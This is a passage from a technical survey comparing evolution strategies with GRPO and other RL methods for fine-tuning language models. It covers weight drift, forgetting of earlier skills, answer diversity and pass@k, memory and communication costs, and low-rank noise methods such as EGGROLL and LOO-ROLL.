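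Liang and colleagues' paper cites earlier work in which intrinsic dimension fell as models grew, and reports indirect signs that curvature becomes more concentrated, but it does not claim that larger models are lower-dimensional. Some accounts go further and say that larger models are simpler to tune. Cognizant's blog post *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes the paper's research as showing that larger models have a lower effective curvature dimension.

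There is little evidence for models above 7 billion weights. Zheng and colleagues improved a 27-billion-weight web agent with a population of only eight, but did not report results for a larger population on the same task.

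## What happens to the weights, earlier skills and variety of answers

An ES update can raise the score even though almost all of its movement is in directions unrelated to the task. That movement stays in the weights and adds up over hundreds of updates. In 2026, several groups compared models tuned by each method to find out what effect this movement has. They agree that ES moves the weights much further than GRPO, but they disagree about whether this makes the model lose earlier skills. Two of the groups also found that ES-tuned models keep a wider range of correct answers.

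### How far the weights move

Hoy and colleagues tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model with 4 billion weights, on four tasks with 200 training examples each: Countdown, competition mathematics, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. ES used 30 copies, a σ of 0.0015 and an α of 0.00075. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on one task.

| Task | Untuned | GRPO | ES, 100 iterations | ES, 300 iterations |
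|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

The comparison between ES and GRPO is only roughly matched. In 100 iterations, ES generated 600,000 answers per task, about 15 times as many as GRPO. The untuned model also averages 61.4% on mathematics in the evaluations for the ES runs and 66.2% in those for the GRPO runs, a gap that training can't have caused.

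The ES and GRPO models differ far more in their weights than in their scores. After training on Countdown, the distance from the original weights was 87.3 for ES and 1.0 for GRPO. After training on all four tasks in turn, the distances were 173 and 1.8. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES left only 2% to 4%. Stable rank, which measures how many directions the change to a weight matrix is spread across, was about 1,100 on average for ES, compared with 60 to 103 for GRPO.

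Some of GRPO's apparent precision may come from rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, a weight of about 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. If a model with 4 billion weights moves a total distance of 1.0, the typical change per weight is about 0.000016. If the saved models use this format, most changes that small would round to zero.

**The random-walk formula.** The ES distance is almost exactly what pure noise would produce. Suppose the reward carries no information, so the z-scores have nothing to do with the noise vectors. In one iteration, each weight moves by α/N times a sum of N random numbers, each multiplied by a z-score. The squared z-scores add up to N, so this movement has a variance of α²/N. Variances of independent movements add, which gives α²T/N after T iterations (here T counts iterations, not tokens). Summing over all $d$ weights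 gives the expected squared distance:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}$$

For a 7-billion-weight model with α = 0.0005, T = 500 and N = 30, the squared distance is 0.00000025 × 500 × 7,000,000,000 / 30, or about 29,200, so the distance is about 171. A single update moves the weights by about 7.6. The distance grows with the square root of T because random steps mostly don't build on each other. If all 500 updates pointed the same way, the total would be about 3,800.

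With Hoy and colleagues' settings, the formula gives a distance of 86.8 after one task and 173.7 after four. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. In a longer test of 500 iterations on Countdown, the squared distance grew almost linearly, at a rate 3.6% below the prediction for the Qwen model and 2.4% above it for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. GRPO's distance stopped growing after about 50 steps.

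Hoy and colleagues conclude that nearly all directions in weight space are flat for the task. The fit supports the slightly weaker claim that nearly all are too flat to pull the weights back noticeably within 500 updates. Normalisation fixes the length of each update regardless of the reward, so a direction can reduce the total only through such a pull. A gently curved direction would look flat in this test but still matter in a longer run.

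A distance of 171 is also about twice the typical distance of 84 between an altered copy and the central model. Late in training, copies at a distance of 84 score clearly below the central model on the trained task. The central model has moved twice as far without such a loss, because the reward corrects drift that hurts this task, though not drift that hurts other tasks.

### Whether ES and GRPO reach the same solution

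Hoy and colleagues tested whether the two solutions belong to the same region of good weights by mixing them in different proportions, such as a quarter of one and three quarters of the other, or half of each. Accuracy changed smoothly as the proportions changed, and some mixtures did as well as or better than both original solutions. The two solutions are therefore linearly connected, meaning that there is no stretch of bad weights on the straight line between them.

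The result is less surprising given how close GRPO's solution is to the original model. The line from the ES solution to the GRPO solution is therefore almost the same as the line from the ES solution back to the original model. Moving along it gradually removes the ES changes and adds the GRPO ones.

The two updates point in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Random noise alone would make the cosine small. But if ES had moved as far along GRPO's direction as GRPO did, the cosine would be about 0.011, around a hundred times larger, even though the ES update is about 87 times as long. Either ES solved the task through different changes, or much of GRPO's movement, like that of ES, is incidental to the task.

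Hoy and colleagues also moved the original model in small steps along the direction of each method's update. Accuracy on the trained task rose quickly along GRPO's direction and fell soon after passing its solution, while along the ES direction it rose gradually over a much longer distance. On general tests, following the ES direction did about as much damage as following a random one. GRPO's direction did more damage per unit of distance, but GRPO moves the weights only a very short distance.

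Ba and colleagues found a similar contrast in four models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, where ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. When they undid every ES change of up to 0.0015, which was 78% to 93% of the changes, accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable. They take this to mean that a small subset of larger changes produces the gains from ES, and suggest that this is why ES can tune so many weights at once.

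However, the large changes look like the tails of a random walk rather than a special subset. In the 7-billion-weight model, 78.4% of changes were below 0.001, 93.0% below 0.0015 and 98.1% below 0.002, close to the 77%, 93% and 98% that a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.00083 gives. The trimmed model also kept 61% of the distance from the original, because the largest changes contribute most to it. A useful control would undo the largest changes and keep the small ones.

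Ba and colleagues also found that the largest changes under ES were mostly in normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, while those under GRPO were mostly in the layers that handle input and output tokens. Rounding may also be partly responsible for this. The largest changes reported are 3/256 and 1/64 for ES, and 1/4096 and 1/1024 for GRPO. Such simple binary fractions are typical of bfloat16, in which larger weights change in coarser steps.

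### The dispute about forgetting

The dispute began in January 2026, when Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley released *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained two small chat models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, on 200 examples from each of four tasks. GRPO beat ES in seven of eight comparisons. They describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but the gap was 22.4 points for Llama on Countdown, where ES reached 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%.

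Abdi and colleagues tested forgetting by training the Qwen model on Countdown and measuring its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. ES had nearly reached its best Countdown score by iteration 200, but its HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 iterations, the ES model's weights had moved about a thousand times as far as the GRPO model's, and they attributed the forgetting to these large, dense changes.

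The ratio varies between experiments, and others measured values of 41 to 107 rather than a thousand. It depends on GRPO's learning rate and the number of steps as well as on ES. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment covered only one model, one trained task and one earlier skill.

Hoy and colleagues found milder forgetting when they trained on four tasks in turn. With 100 ES iterations per task, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the whole sequence under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Training on one task sometimes helped another. Under ES, the chemistry score rose by almost 6 points before training on chemistry began.

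The paper calls ES comparatively stable at 100 iterations, but its second model, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 37.4% to 20.3% on Countdown after ES training on three more tasks, while the GRPO version rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. The Qwen model forgot clearly more with 300 iterations per task than with 100, as expected if the random walk causes the forgetting.

#### Cognizant's reply

The laboratory behind the 2025 ES paper responded with a larger study, *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), which Cognizant (2026) announced on 2 June. The researchers used Qwen2.5 3B for most tests, trained it on 200 examples of Countdown, GSM8K or ProofWriter (a test of logical reasoning), and then measured up to six other skills.

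Training on Countdown again caused forgetting, but in one run the HellaSwag score fell by 8% over the first 300 iterations and returned to its original level by the end. Training on GSM8K or ProofWriter caused no pronounced loss on average. GRPO also caused forgetting in one case, where training on ProofWriter sharply lowered the GSM8K score. Across all models and tasks, the median change in an earlier skill was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore prefer the term performance drift, which may reverse, to irreversible forgetting.

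Their own averages show how reliable such a recovery is. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at the end of training on Countdown, with the spread over three runs.

| Task | 30 copies | 128 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (trained) | +45.3 ± 0.3 | +48.6 ± 0.9 | +48.4 ± 1.1 |
| GSM8K | −9.5 ± 11.5 | +0.9 ± 2.0 | −4.2 ± 5.7 |
| ProofWriter | −2.0 ± 5.7 | −1.4 ± 9.3 | +6.5 ± 3.7 |
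| HellaSwag | −8.2 ± 9.0 | +0.5 ± 2.0 | +0.1 ± 1.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | −2.8 ± 1.0 | −0.9 ± 0.3 | −0.7 ± 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | −2.0 ± 0.5 | −0.4 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | −6.5 ± 2.6 | −2.4 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 1.7 |
| Average of earlier skills | −5.2 ± 4.7 | −0.6 ± 1.9 | +0.3 ± 1.8 |

With 30 copies, HellaSwag still ended 8.2 points down on average, so the recovery didn't happen in every run. The losses on PIQA, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro were also fairly consistent. A random walk explains why skills sometimes recover and why they don't do so reliably. The weights as a whole keep moving further from their starting point, but a skill that depends on only a few directions can recover by chance and later decline again.

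The other columns are the best evidence that the random walk causes the forgetting. Increasing the number of copies from 30 to 128 cuts the squared drift to less than a quarter. The average loss nearly disappears, and Countdown improves slightly, but the larger run takes more than four times as many answers.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards the original model during training. In its simplest form, such a pull subtracts a small fraction λ of the accumulated change at every iteration:

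$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n - \lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

In a flat direction, the noise and the pull then balance, and the variance settles at about α²/(2λN) instead of growing with T. A random walk without the pull would reach that variance after 1/(2λ) iterations. If λ is 0.01, that is 50 iterations, and the distance in the 7-billion-weight example stops at about 54 instead of reaching 171. Without the pull, keeping the distance that small for 500 iterations would take 300 copies. The pull also acts on useful changes, but the reward keeps renewing them.

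Schweighofer and colleagues report that their method stabilised earlier skills about as well as using a large population did, without lowering accuracy on the trained task. The method is a counterpart in ES to GRPO's KL penalty, but it limits change in the weights rather than in the outputs.

#### The explanation from overfitting

In August, Ba and colleagues reported that ES mostly preserved earlier skills despite the large drift. They trained three chat models on all of GSM8K, which has several thousand problems, and a small reasoning model on DeepScaleR, a larger set of math problems. They attribute the forgetting reported in January to overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted too closely to its 200 training examples.

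The measurements show little forgetting. On five tasks outside the training, the three chat models' average accuracy with a single sampled answer changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points under ES, and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 points under GRPO. GRPO did better on all three models, so the claim that ES preserves skills better depends on measures that allow many attempts.

Overfitting is probably not the main explanation. Schweighofer and colleagues nearly eliminated the average loss by adding copies, with the same number of training examples. Their models also did well on new Countdown puzzles, so they had not just memorised the training puzzles. Training on 200 GSM8K examples caused no pronounced forgetting on average, so Ba and colleagues had chosen a task on which ES causes little forgetting anyway.

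The random walk was also shorter in Ba and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model. A bell curve fitted to the weight changes implies that a typical weight moved by about 0.0008, whereas it would move by 0.002 over 500 iterations with 30 copies and the usual α. Their models had also learned less, which gave them less opportunity to forget. On GSM8K, ES raised the smallest chat model's accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, and slightly lowered the accuracy of the largest.

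The January result therefore holds for long runs with 30 copies on Countdown, but a developer can avoid most of the damage by stopping earlier, using more copies or anchoring the weights. Some other training tasks cause less damage. GRPO is usually still safer for earlier skills than evolution strategies with 30 copies and no early stopping or anchoring.

### How large drift can go with a small KL divergence

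Qiu and colleagues measured a lower KL divergence for ES than for GRPO on their length task, which seems hard to square with weights that have moved a hundred times as far. Both can be true because KL divergence measures changes in the output probabilities on particular prompts. For a small change δ to the weights, it is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F_x\, \delta$$

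The matrix $F_x$, called the Fisher information, describes how strongly each direction in weight space affects the answers to prompt $x$. Moving the weights in a direction that hardly affects the answers adds distance but almost no divergence.

On Countdown, the task used for training, Hoy and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 0.21 nats for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. Per unit of squared distance, GRPO's weight changes affected the outputs about 14,000 times as much as ES's did.

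But $F_x$ is different for every kind of prompt, so a small divergence on the trained task is weak evidence about the divergence on other tasks. When Hoy and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics next, the median divergence for ES was 0.08 on mathematics and 0.31 on chemistry, while for GRPO it was about 0.01 on both. Over the whole sequence, the divergence on other tasks averaged 53% of that on the trained task for ES and 23% for GRPO. These ratios varied a lot between the three runs, and one GRPO run had a divergence of 4.4 on BoolQ after training on chemistry.

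The low divergence of ES on the length task is therefore compatible with the forgetting that others found on unrelated tasks.

### Why policy gradients narrow the range of answers

Tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Researchers often measure variety by entropy, $H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$, which is highest when all answers are equally likely and zero when one answer is certain.

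A policy gradient favours answers that are already common, even when rarer ones are also correct. Suppose a question has a common correct answer with a probability of 0.6, a rare correct one with 0.1, and a wrong one with 0.3. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.7. If the model has one adjustable raw score per answer, the expected gradient for each score is the answer's probability times its advantage: 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.675, 0.097 and 0.228. The rare correct answer has become less likely because the common answer's score rose six times as much.

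Ba and colleagues cite a formula for the change in entropy, where η is the step size:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\; \text{Cov}\big(\log p_a,\; p_a A_a\big)$$

Entropy falls when likely answers tend to have positive advantages, which is normal for a model that is already fairly good. Sampling makes this fall worse because GRPO can't reinforce an answer it never samples, and an answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

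ES with greedy decoding favors concentrated probabilities less than training on sampled answers does. Once a correct token is the most likely one, raising its probability from 60% to 99% doesn't improve the copy's score, though a wider margin makes the answer less likely to change when noise is added to the weights. With sampled answers, the same increase raises the average reward considerably. So part of any difference in variety may come from greedy decoding during training rather than from searching in parameter space.

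Ba and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that a varied population of models finds more solutions than a uniform one with the same average success rate. If two copies solve a problem with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, one answer from each gives a 91% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for two answers from a single model that succeeds half the time. But ES discards the population and keeps the central model. The theorem that extends the advantage to that model assumes that its success rates closely match those of a reward-weighted mixture of the copies, which ES doesn't guarantee.

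### Accuracy with one attempt and with many

Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, shows whether narrowing has removed solutions that the model could previously find. If a model gives $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ are correct, the standard estimate for that problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

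*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), by Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, also at Cognizant, is the widest comparison so far and covers models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The team trained six Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights on GSM8K themselves, using both methods. GRPO scored higher on pass@1, the two were typically level at $k = 2$, and ES scored higher at larger $k$. For the three Qwen2.5 models, even the untuned model overtook GRPO when $k$ was large enough, but it didn't overtake ES.

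For the larger test, they trained only the ES models, on harder mathematics problems. The RL models were published checkpoints: Oat-Zero at 7 billion weights and SimpleRL-Zoo models at 14 and 32 billion. ES again had higher pass@k on all three benchmarks at 7 and 14 billion weights. At 32 billion, ES was clearly ahead on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, but roughly level with RL on the other two. This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier mathematics tests, which also used finished RL models.

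The next table counts problems that the 7-billion-weight models gained or lost relative to the untuned model.

| Benchmark | Gained, ES | Gained, RL | Lost, ES | Lost, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

After training, the ES model had lost the ability to solve 24 problems and the RL model 106. The ES model also gained more new solutions, which matters because a model could keep all its old ones by learning nothing. On over a quarter of the problems it lost, the RL model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. Hayes and colleagues call these losses forgetting, but the problems were in mathematics, the subject of the training, so the losses don't contradict the damage to other skills under ES.

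Ba and colleagues ran their own GRPO baselines. Like Hayes and colleagues in the GSM8K test, they matched the two methods' estimated computation by giving ES four times as many answers. Each cell shows average pass@1 and pass@32 as percentages. The averages cover six tasks for the first three models and four mathematics benchmarks for the last.

| Model | Untuned | GRPO | ES | ES, then GRPO | GRPO, then ES |
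|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 | 42.3 / 80.0 | 42.1 / 79.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 | 46.7 / 76.5 | 46.6 / 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 | 60.8 / 82.0 | 60.4 / 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 | 52.3 / 79.2 | 51.6 / 78.2 |

On every model, GRPO has the higher pass@1 and ES has the higher pass@32. ES's lead in pass@32 is modest, at 0.9 to 3.4 points, and on the last model a single problem in a 30-problem competition set changes the average by 0.8 points.

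Pass@32 is also a poor measure for two of the six tasks. GPQA normally offers four choices and CommonsenseQA five, so a model that guessed at random would score over 99.9% with 32 attempts. More random answers would therefore raise the average without any gain in knowledge. ES still leads GRPO by 1 to 3 points on the other four tasks, so the main finding holds. But Ba and colleagues use GPQA to illustrate the effect during training, and the effect is hardest to interpret on that task.

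A majority vote is a better test of whether the variety is useful, since scattered wrong guesses don't win votes. Hayes and colleagues found that ES overtook RL when the vote included enough answers, and that voting with the RL model's answers did worse than voting with the untuned model's on two of three benchmarks. Ba and colleagues found closer results with votes over 32 answers. ES scored 50.4% and GRPO 50.2% on the smallest chat model, and GRPO led by 56.6% to 56.0% on Llama.

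#### Methods that preserve entropy in RL

Neither study tested ES against RL with measures to keep answers varied, so nobody knows how much of the gap such measures would close. Hayes and colleagues' own GRPO runs had no KL penalty and a standard clip of 0.2. They discuss several remedies:

- A KL penalty discourages the model from abandoning answers that the original could give.
- Raising the upper clipping limit gives rare tokens more room. At a clip of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops receiving a push at 0.012, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96.
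- Vector Policy Optimization trains for sets of answers that do well on different parts of the reward. It improves pass@k but lowers pass@1.

They argue that these methods add settings that are hard to tune and don't remove the underlying conflict. That may be right, but they compared against RL without any method for preserving variety. The comparison also lacks a simpler baseline, the RL model sampled at a higher temperature. Hayes and colleagues sampled all the models at 0.6, and raising the temperature would spread out the RL model's answers again without any training. Comparing checkpoints with equal pass@1 would also help, because GRPO had usually gained more accuracy by the time its variety was measured.

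### Using one method after the other

GRPO does better with one attempt and ES with many, so Ba and colleagues split the same total number of updates equally between the two methods. The last two columns of the table above show the results.

ES followed by GRPO worked best on the small DeepSeek reasoning model, where it kept most of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and had the highest pass@32 of all five versions. Much of its lead in pass@32 came from one competition set, AIME 2024, where it solved 23 of 30 problems within 32 attempts, compared with 21 for ES alone and 20 for GRPO alone.

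On Llama, running ES before GRPO gave a lower pass@32 than GRPO alone, mainly because the GPQA score fell from 90.4% in the untuned model to 79.3%. Running ES after GRPO brought pass@32 almost back to the untuned model's level, but pass@1 was half a point lower than with GRPO alone. On the two Qwen models, both orders had a lower pass@1 than GRPO alone and a lower pass@32 than ES alone.

No order improved on both methods at once for any model, and most results fall between those of the two methods used separately. A GRPO run stopped halfway might give similar results. Without that control, only one promising result, on one small model, suggests that combining the methods does more than stopping RL early.

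## Compute, memory and parallel running

Whether ES is more efficient than RL depends on whether one measures the number of answers scored, the amount of arithmetic, the memory used or the running time. The Countdown experiments held only the number of answers equal, at 3 million per run.

Generating one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and ES needs little other computation. Policy-gradient RL also passes each answer through the network again and backpropagates, which adds about six more operations per weight for each token. RL therefore does roughly four times as much arithmetic per answer as ES. Ba et al. and Hayes et al. used the same ratio when they gave ES four times as many answers as GRPO.

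A run of 3 million 200-token answers on a 7-billion-weight model takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations with ES and 3.4 × 10¹⁹ with RL. An H100, a graphics card common in AI training, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, according to Sarkar and colleagues. At that rate, one card would need 2.3 hours for the ES run and 9.3 hours for the RL run.

Real runs take much longer, because a model generates its tokens one at a time and the card spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs 4.2 milliseconds to read 14 gigabytes of weights, and it has to read them again for every token. A batch of 200-token answers therefore takes at least 0.84 seconds. With 30 cards, one per altered copy, 500 iterations of ES take at least seven minutes. On a single card, the copies run one after another, which takes at least three and a half hours.

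### Memory

ES has its clearest advantage in memory. The usual way to train all the weights of a model is mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but keeps some 32-bit numbers for accuracy. With the optimizer Adam, a 7-billion-weight model needs the following:

| Stored numbers | Bytes per weight | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 14 |
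| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 28 |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 |
| Total | 16 | 112 |

Backpropagation also needs the intermediate results from every layer. ES needs only the 14 gigabytes of weights, plus working space for one layer's noise and for the text the model is generating. As in MeZO, the program changes the weights in place and regenerates the noise from its seed to undo the change after scoring.

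In *ESSAM*, Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on seven chat models. ESSAM is a variant of ES that steers training towards flat regions. It first steps away from the better copies, scores a second population there, and uses those scores to update the original weights. On school mathematics, ESSAM's average accuracy came within 0.1 points of GRPO's, while plain ES was 2.4 points behind. The table gives graphics memory for four of the models in gibibytes, each 7% larger than a gigabyte.

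| Model | PPO | GRPO | ES and ESSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 57.3 | 34.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 209.0 | 102.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 314.4 | 212.9 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 314.4 | 219.5 | 21.5 |

GRPO used 8 to 13 times as much memory as ES across the seven models, but this probably overstates how much more it needs. PPO used almost the same amount of memory for each of the two largest models, close to the capacity of four 80-gigabyte cards, which suggests that the software filled whatever memory was available. The ES figure for the 7-billion-weight model is only enough for one copy of the weights, whereas ESSAM can run several processes in parallel, each with its own model. Four processes would need about 80 gibibytes.

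RL also has ways to save memory. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + AB^\top$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$, with 16 columns each, together contain only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. At that ratio, a 7-billion-weight model has about 55 million trainable numbers. At 16 bytes each, they take 0.9 gigabytes, which brings the total memory before intermediate results to about 15 gigabytes instead of 112. The program can save more memory by recomputing many of the intermediate results when it needs them, but this takes extra arithmetic. Training fewer weights need not prevent RL from working, since a model has learned mathematical reasoning through only 13 adjustable numbers.

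Sharding divides the memory between cards without reducing the total, so 112 gigabytes spread over eight cards is 14 per card. This helps only laboratories with several cards. Zheng and colleagues tuned their 27-billion-weight web agent on four 80-gigabyte cards. Training every weight with Adam would have needed about 432 gigabytes, which would not have fitted in their 320 even with perfect sharding. RL with adapters would probably have fitted, so their experiment shows an advantage for ES only when every weight is trained.

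### Exchanging seeds and scores

ES also needs very little communication between machines. As in the 2017 experiments, each machine can rebuild the others' noise from random seeds, so the machines only need to exchange seeds and scores.

An evolution strategy with a population of 30 exchanges 360 bytes per update, at 8 bytes per seed and 4 per score. A full 16-bit gradient for 7 billion weights is 14 gigabytes, about 39 million times as much. The time saved depends on the connection speed. At 100 gigabits a second, common between machines in a data centre, the gradient takes 1.1 seconds to send, which matters little if generating the answers takes a minute. At one gigabit a second it takes almost two minutes, so seed sharing is most useful for machines in different places. Adapters reduce the gradient to about 110 megabytes, which also narrows the gap in communication.

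In exchange, every machine has to regenerate the noise for the whole population, which is 210 billion random numbers per update in this example.

Sarkar and colleagues compressed the scores further for populations of over a million. Their program compares the two copies in each mirrored pair and records only whether the first did better, worse or the same. Five results fit into one byte, because 3⁵ is 243 and a byte has 256 values. The results for 1,048,576 copies therefore take about 105 kilobytes, whatever the size of the model. But their system for tuning transformers, the usual architecture for language models, computes the update in one place and broadcasts the new weights. Sending gigabytes is evidently practical between cards with fast links.

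RL systems can also avoid some of the time spent waiting. In the simplest arrangement, the cards generate a batch of answers, wait for the longest one to finish, and then train. With asynchronous generation, some cards keep generating with slightly outdated weights while others train, and PPO's probability ratio partly corrects for the outdated weights. A standard ES iteration also has to wait for its slowest copy.

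### Why separate copies are slow

The main obstacle to large populations is that each copy has different weights. A graphics card is efficient when it reads a weight once and uses it for many answers. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that an H100 must do about 300 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, that requires a batch of at least 324 answers generated with the same weights.

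If every answer in the batch comes from a different copy of the model, the GPU has to read a separate set of weights for each one. It then does less than one operation per byte read, however large the batch is, so its arithmetic units are busy less than 0.4% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues largely avoid this on Countdown because each copy of the model answers 200 prompts. By the same formula, a batch of 200 reaches about 190 operations per byte, nearly two thirds of the target. Efficiency falls as the shorter answers finish, because the program can't fill their places with answers from another copy. The larger drawback is that 6,000 answers test only 30 noise vectors. Giving each answer its own copy would test more, but it would be extremely slow with ordinary noise.

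### Low-rank noise

Sarkar and colleagues removed most of this obstacle with EGGROLL, short for Evolution Guided General Optimisation via Low-rank Learning. It gives the noise the same structure as an adapter. For a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the program draws a random matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns and a random matrix $B$ with $n$ rows and $r$ columns, and forms

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\, AB^\top$$

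The factor $1/\sqrt{r}$ keeps the variance of each entry at 1. The rank $r$ is the number of linearly independent rows of $E$. It can be as low as 1, in which case every row is a multiple of the same row.

The card never needs to build the altered weights. For an input $x$ to the layer, the output is

$$(W + \sigma E)\,x = Wx + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}\, A\,(B^\top x)$$

All the copies share the multiplication by $W$, which is most of the computation, so they can generate their answers in one batch. With rank one, $B^\top x$ is a single number, and each copy's correction is that number times a vector. For a layer of width 8,192, this adds about 0.03% more arithmetic, and the batch size needed to use the GPU fully rises only from 324 to 352. The noise also takes little memory, because a rank-one change to a matrix of width 4,096 needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

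Although each copy's noise has low rank, the update can still have full rank because it adds up many different matrices. A small example shows this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each product on the left has rank one, and their sum has rank two, the most a 2 × 2 matrix can have. In general, an update from $N$ independent noise matrices has rank min($Nr$, $m$, $n$). A matrix of width 4,096 therefore needs at least 4,096 rank-one directions for a full-rank update. With 30 directions, the update has rank 30, though later updates add new directions. An ordinary adapter is more restricted because its total correction never exceeds rank $r$.

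In a speed test on one card, EGGROLL reached 91% of the speed of ordinary batched inference. Sarkar and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold speed gain over ES with full-rank noise at large populations. They timed a linear model of width 8,192 with noise generated in advance. Running a complete language model also involves reading the stored memory of earlier text and handling answers of different lengths, so the 91% figure doesn't directly apply to it.

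### What rank-one noise costs

Rank-one noise covers only a tiny part of the space of possible changes, so one might expect a much worse estimate of the gradient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, found that it makes little difference for wide layers. Suppose that the score changes linearly with the weights and that $G$ is the true gradient for one matrix. With $N$ mirrored pairs, the variance of the estimate is

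$$\frac{\lVert G \rVert^2}{N}\left(mn + 1 + \frac{2(m+n+1)}{r}\right)$$

Full-rank noise gives only the $mn + 1$ term of the variance. At a width of 4,096, rank-one noise adds 16,386 to 16.8 million, or 0.098%. Sampling a few directions out of millions already makes the estimate so noisy that restricting the shape of each direction hardly matters. Measurements on small blocks of a Qwen3 model agree with the formula. For a block of width 16, the formula predicts 25.7% more variance than full-rank noise, and Kaya and Hashemi measured 26.4%.

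Low-rank noise can also change the average direction of the update when the score function is more complicated than a quadratic. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function on which rank-one EGGROLL moves away from a maximum. The problem shrinks as σ falls or the rank rises, and rank one seems good enough in practice. In two blocks of the Qwen3 model, the average of 8,192 directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the block's true gradient at every rank they tried. In full training runs, rank eight took 12% to 25% longer per iteration than rank one and gave no reproducible gain in reward.

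Kaya and Hashemi's own improvement, LOO-ROLL, concerns the baseline. EGGROLL scores each noise matrix twice, in a mirrored pair. LOO-ROLL scores it once and compares the result with the average of all the *other* copies, written $\bar R_{-n}$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(R_n - \bar R_{-n}\big)E_n, \qquad R_n - \bar R_{-n} = \frac{N}{N-1}\big(R_n - \bar R\big)$$

Suppose four copies score 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The baseline for the best copy is the average of the other three, 0.333, so its advantage is 0.267. Subtracting the average of all four instead gives 0.2, which is 3/4 as large, and this ratio is the same for every copy. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference, so LOO-ROLL amounts to the simple baseline of Qiu and colleagues with low-rank noise.

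LOO-ROLL can test twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations, which halved the squared error of the gradient estimate. The next table shows LOO-ROLL's lead over EGGROLL in percentage points for some of the settings, averaged over five paired runs.

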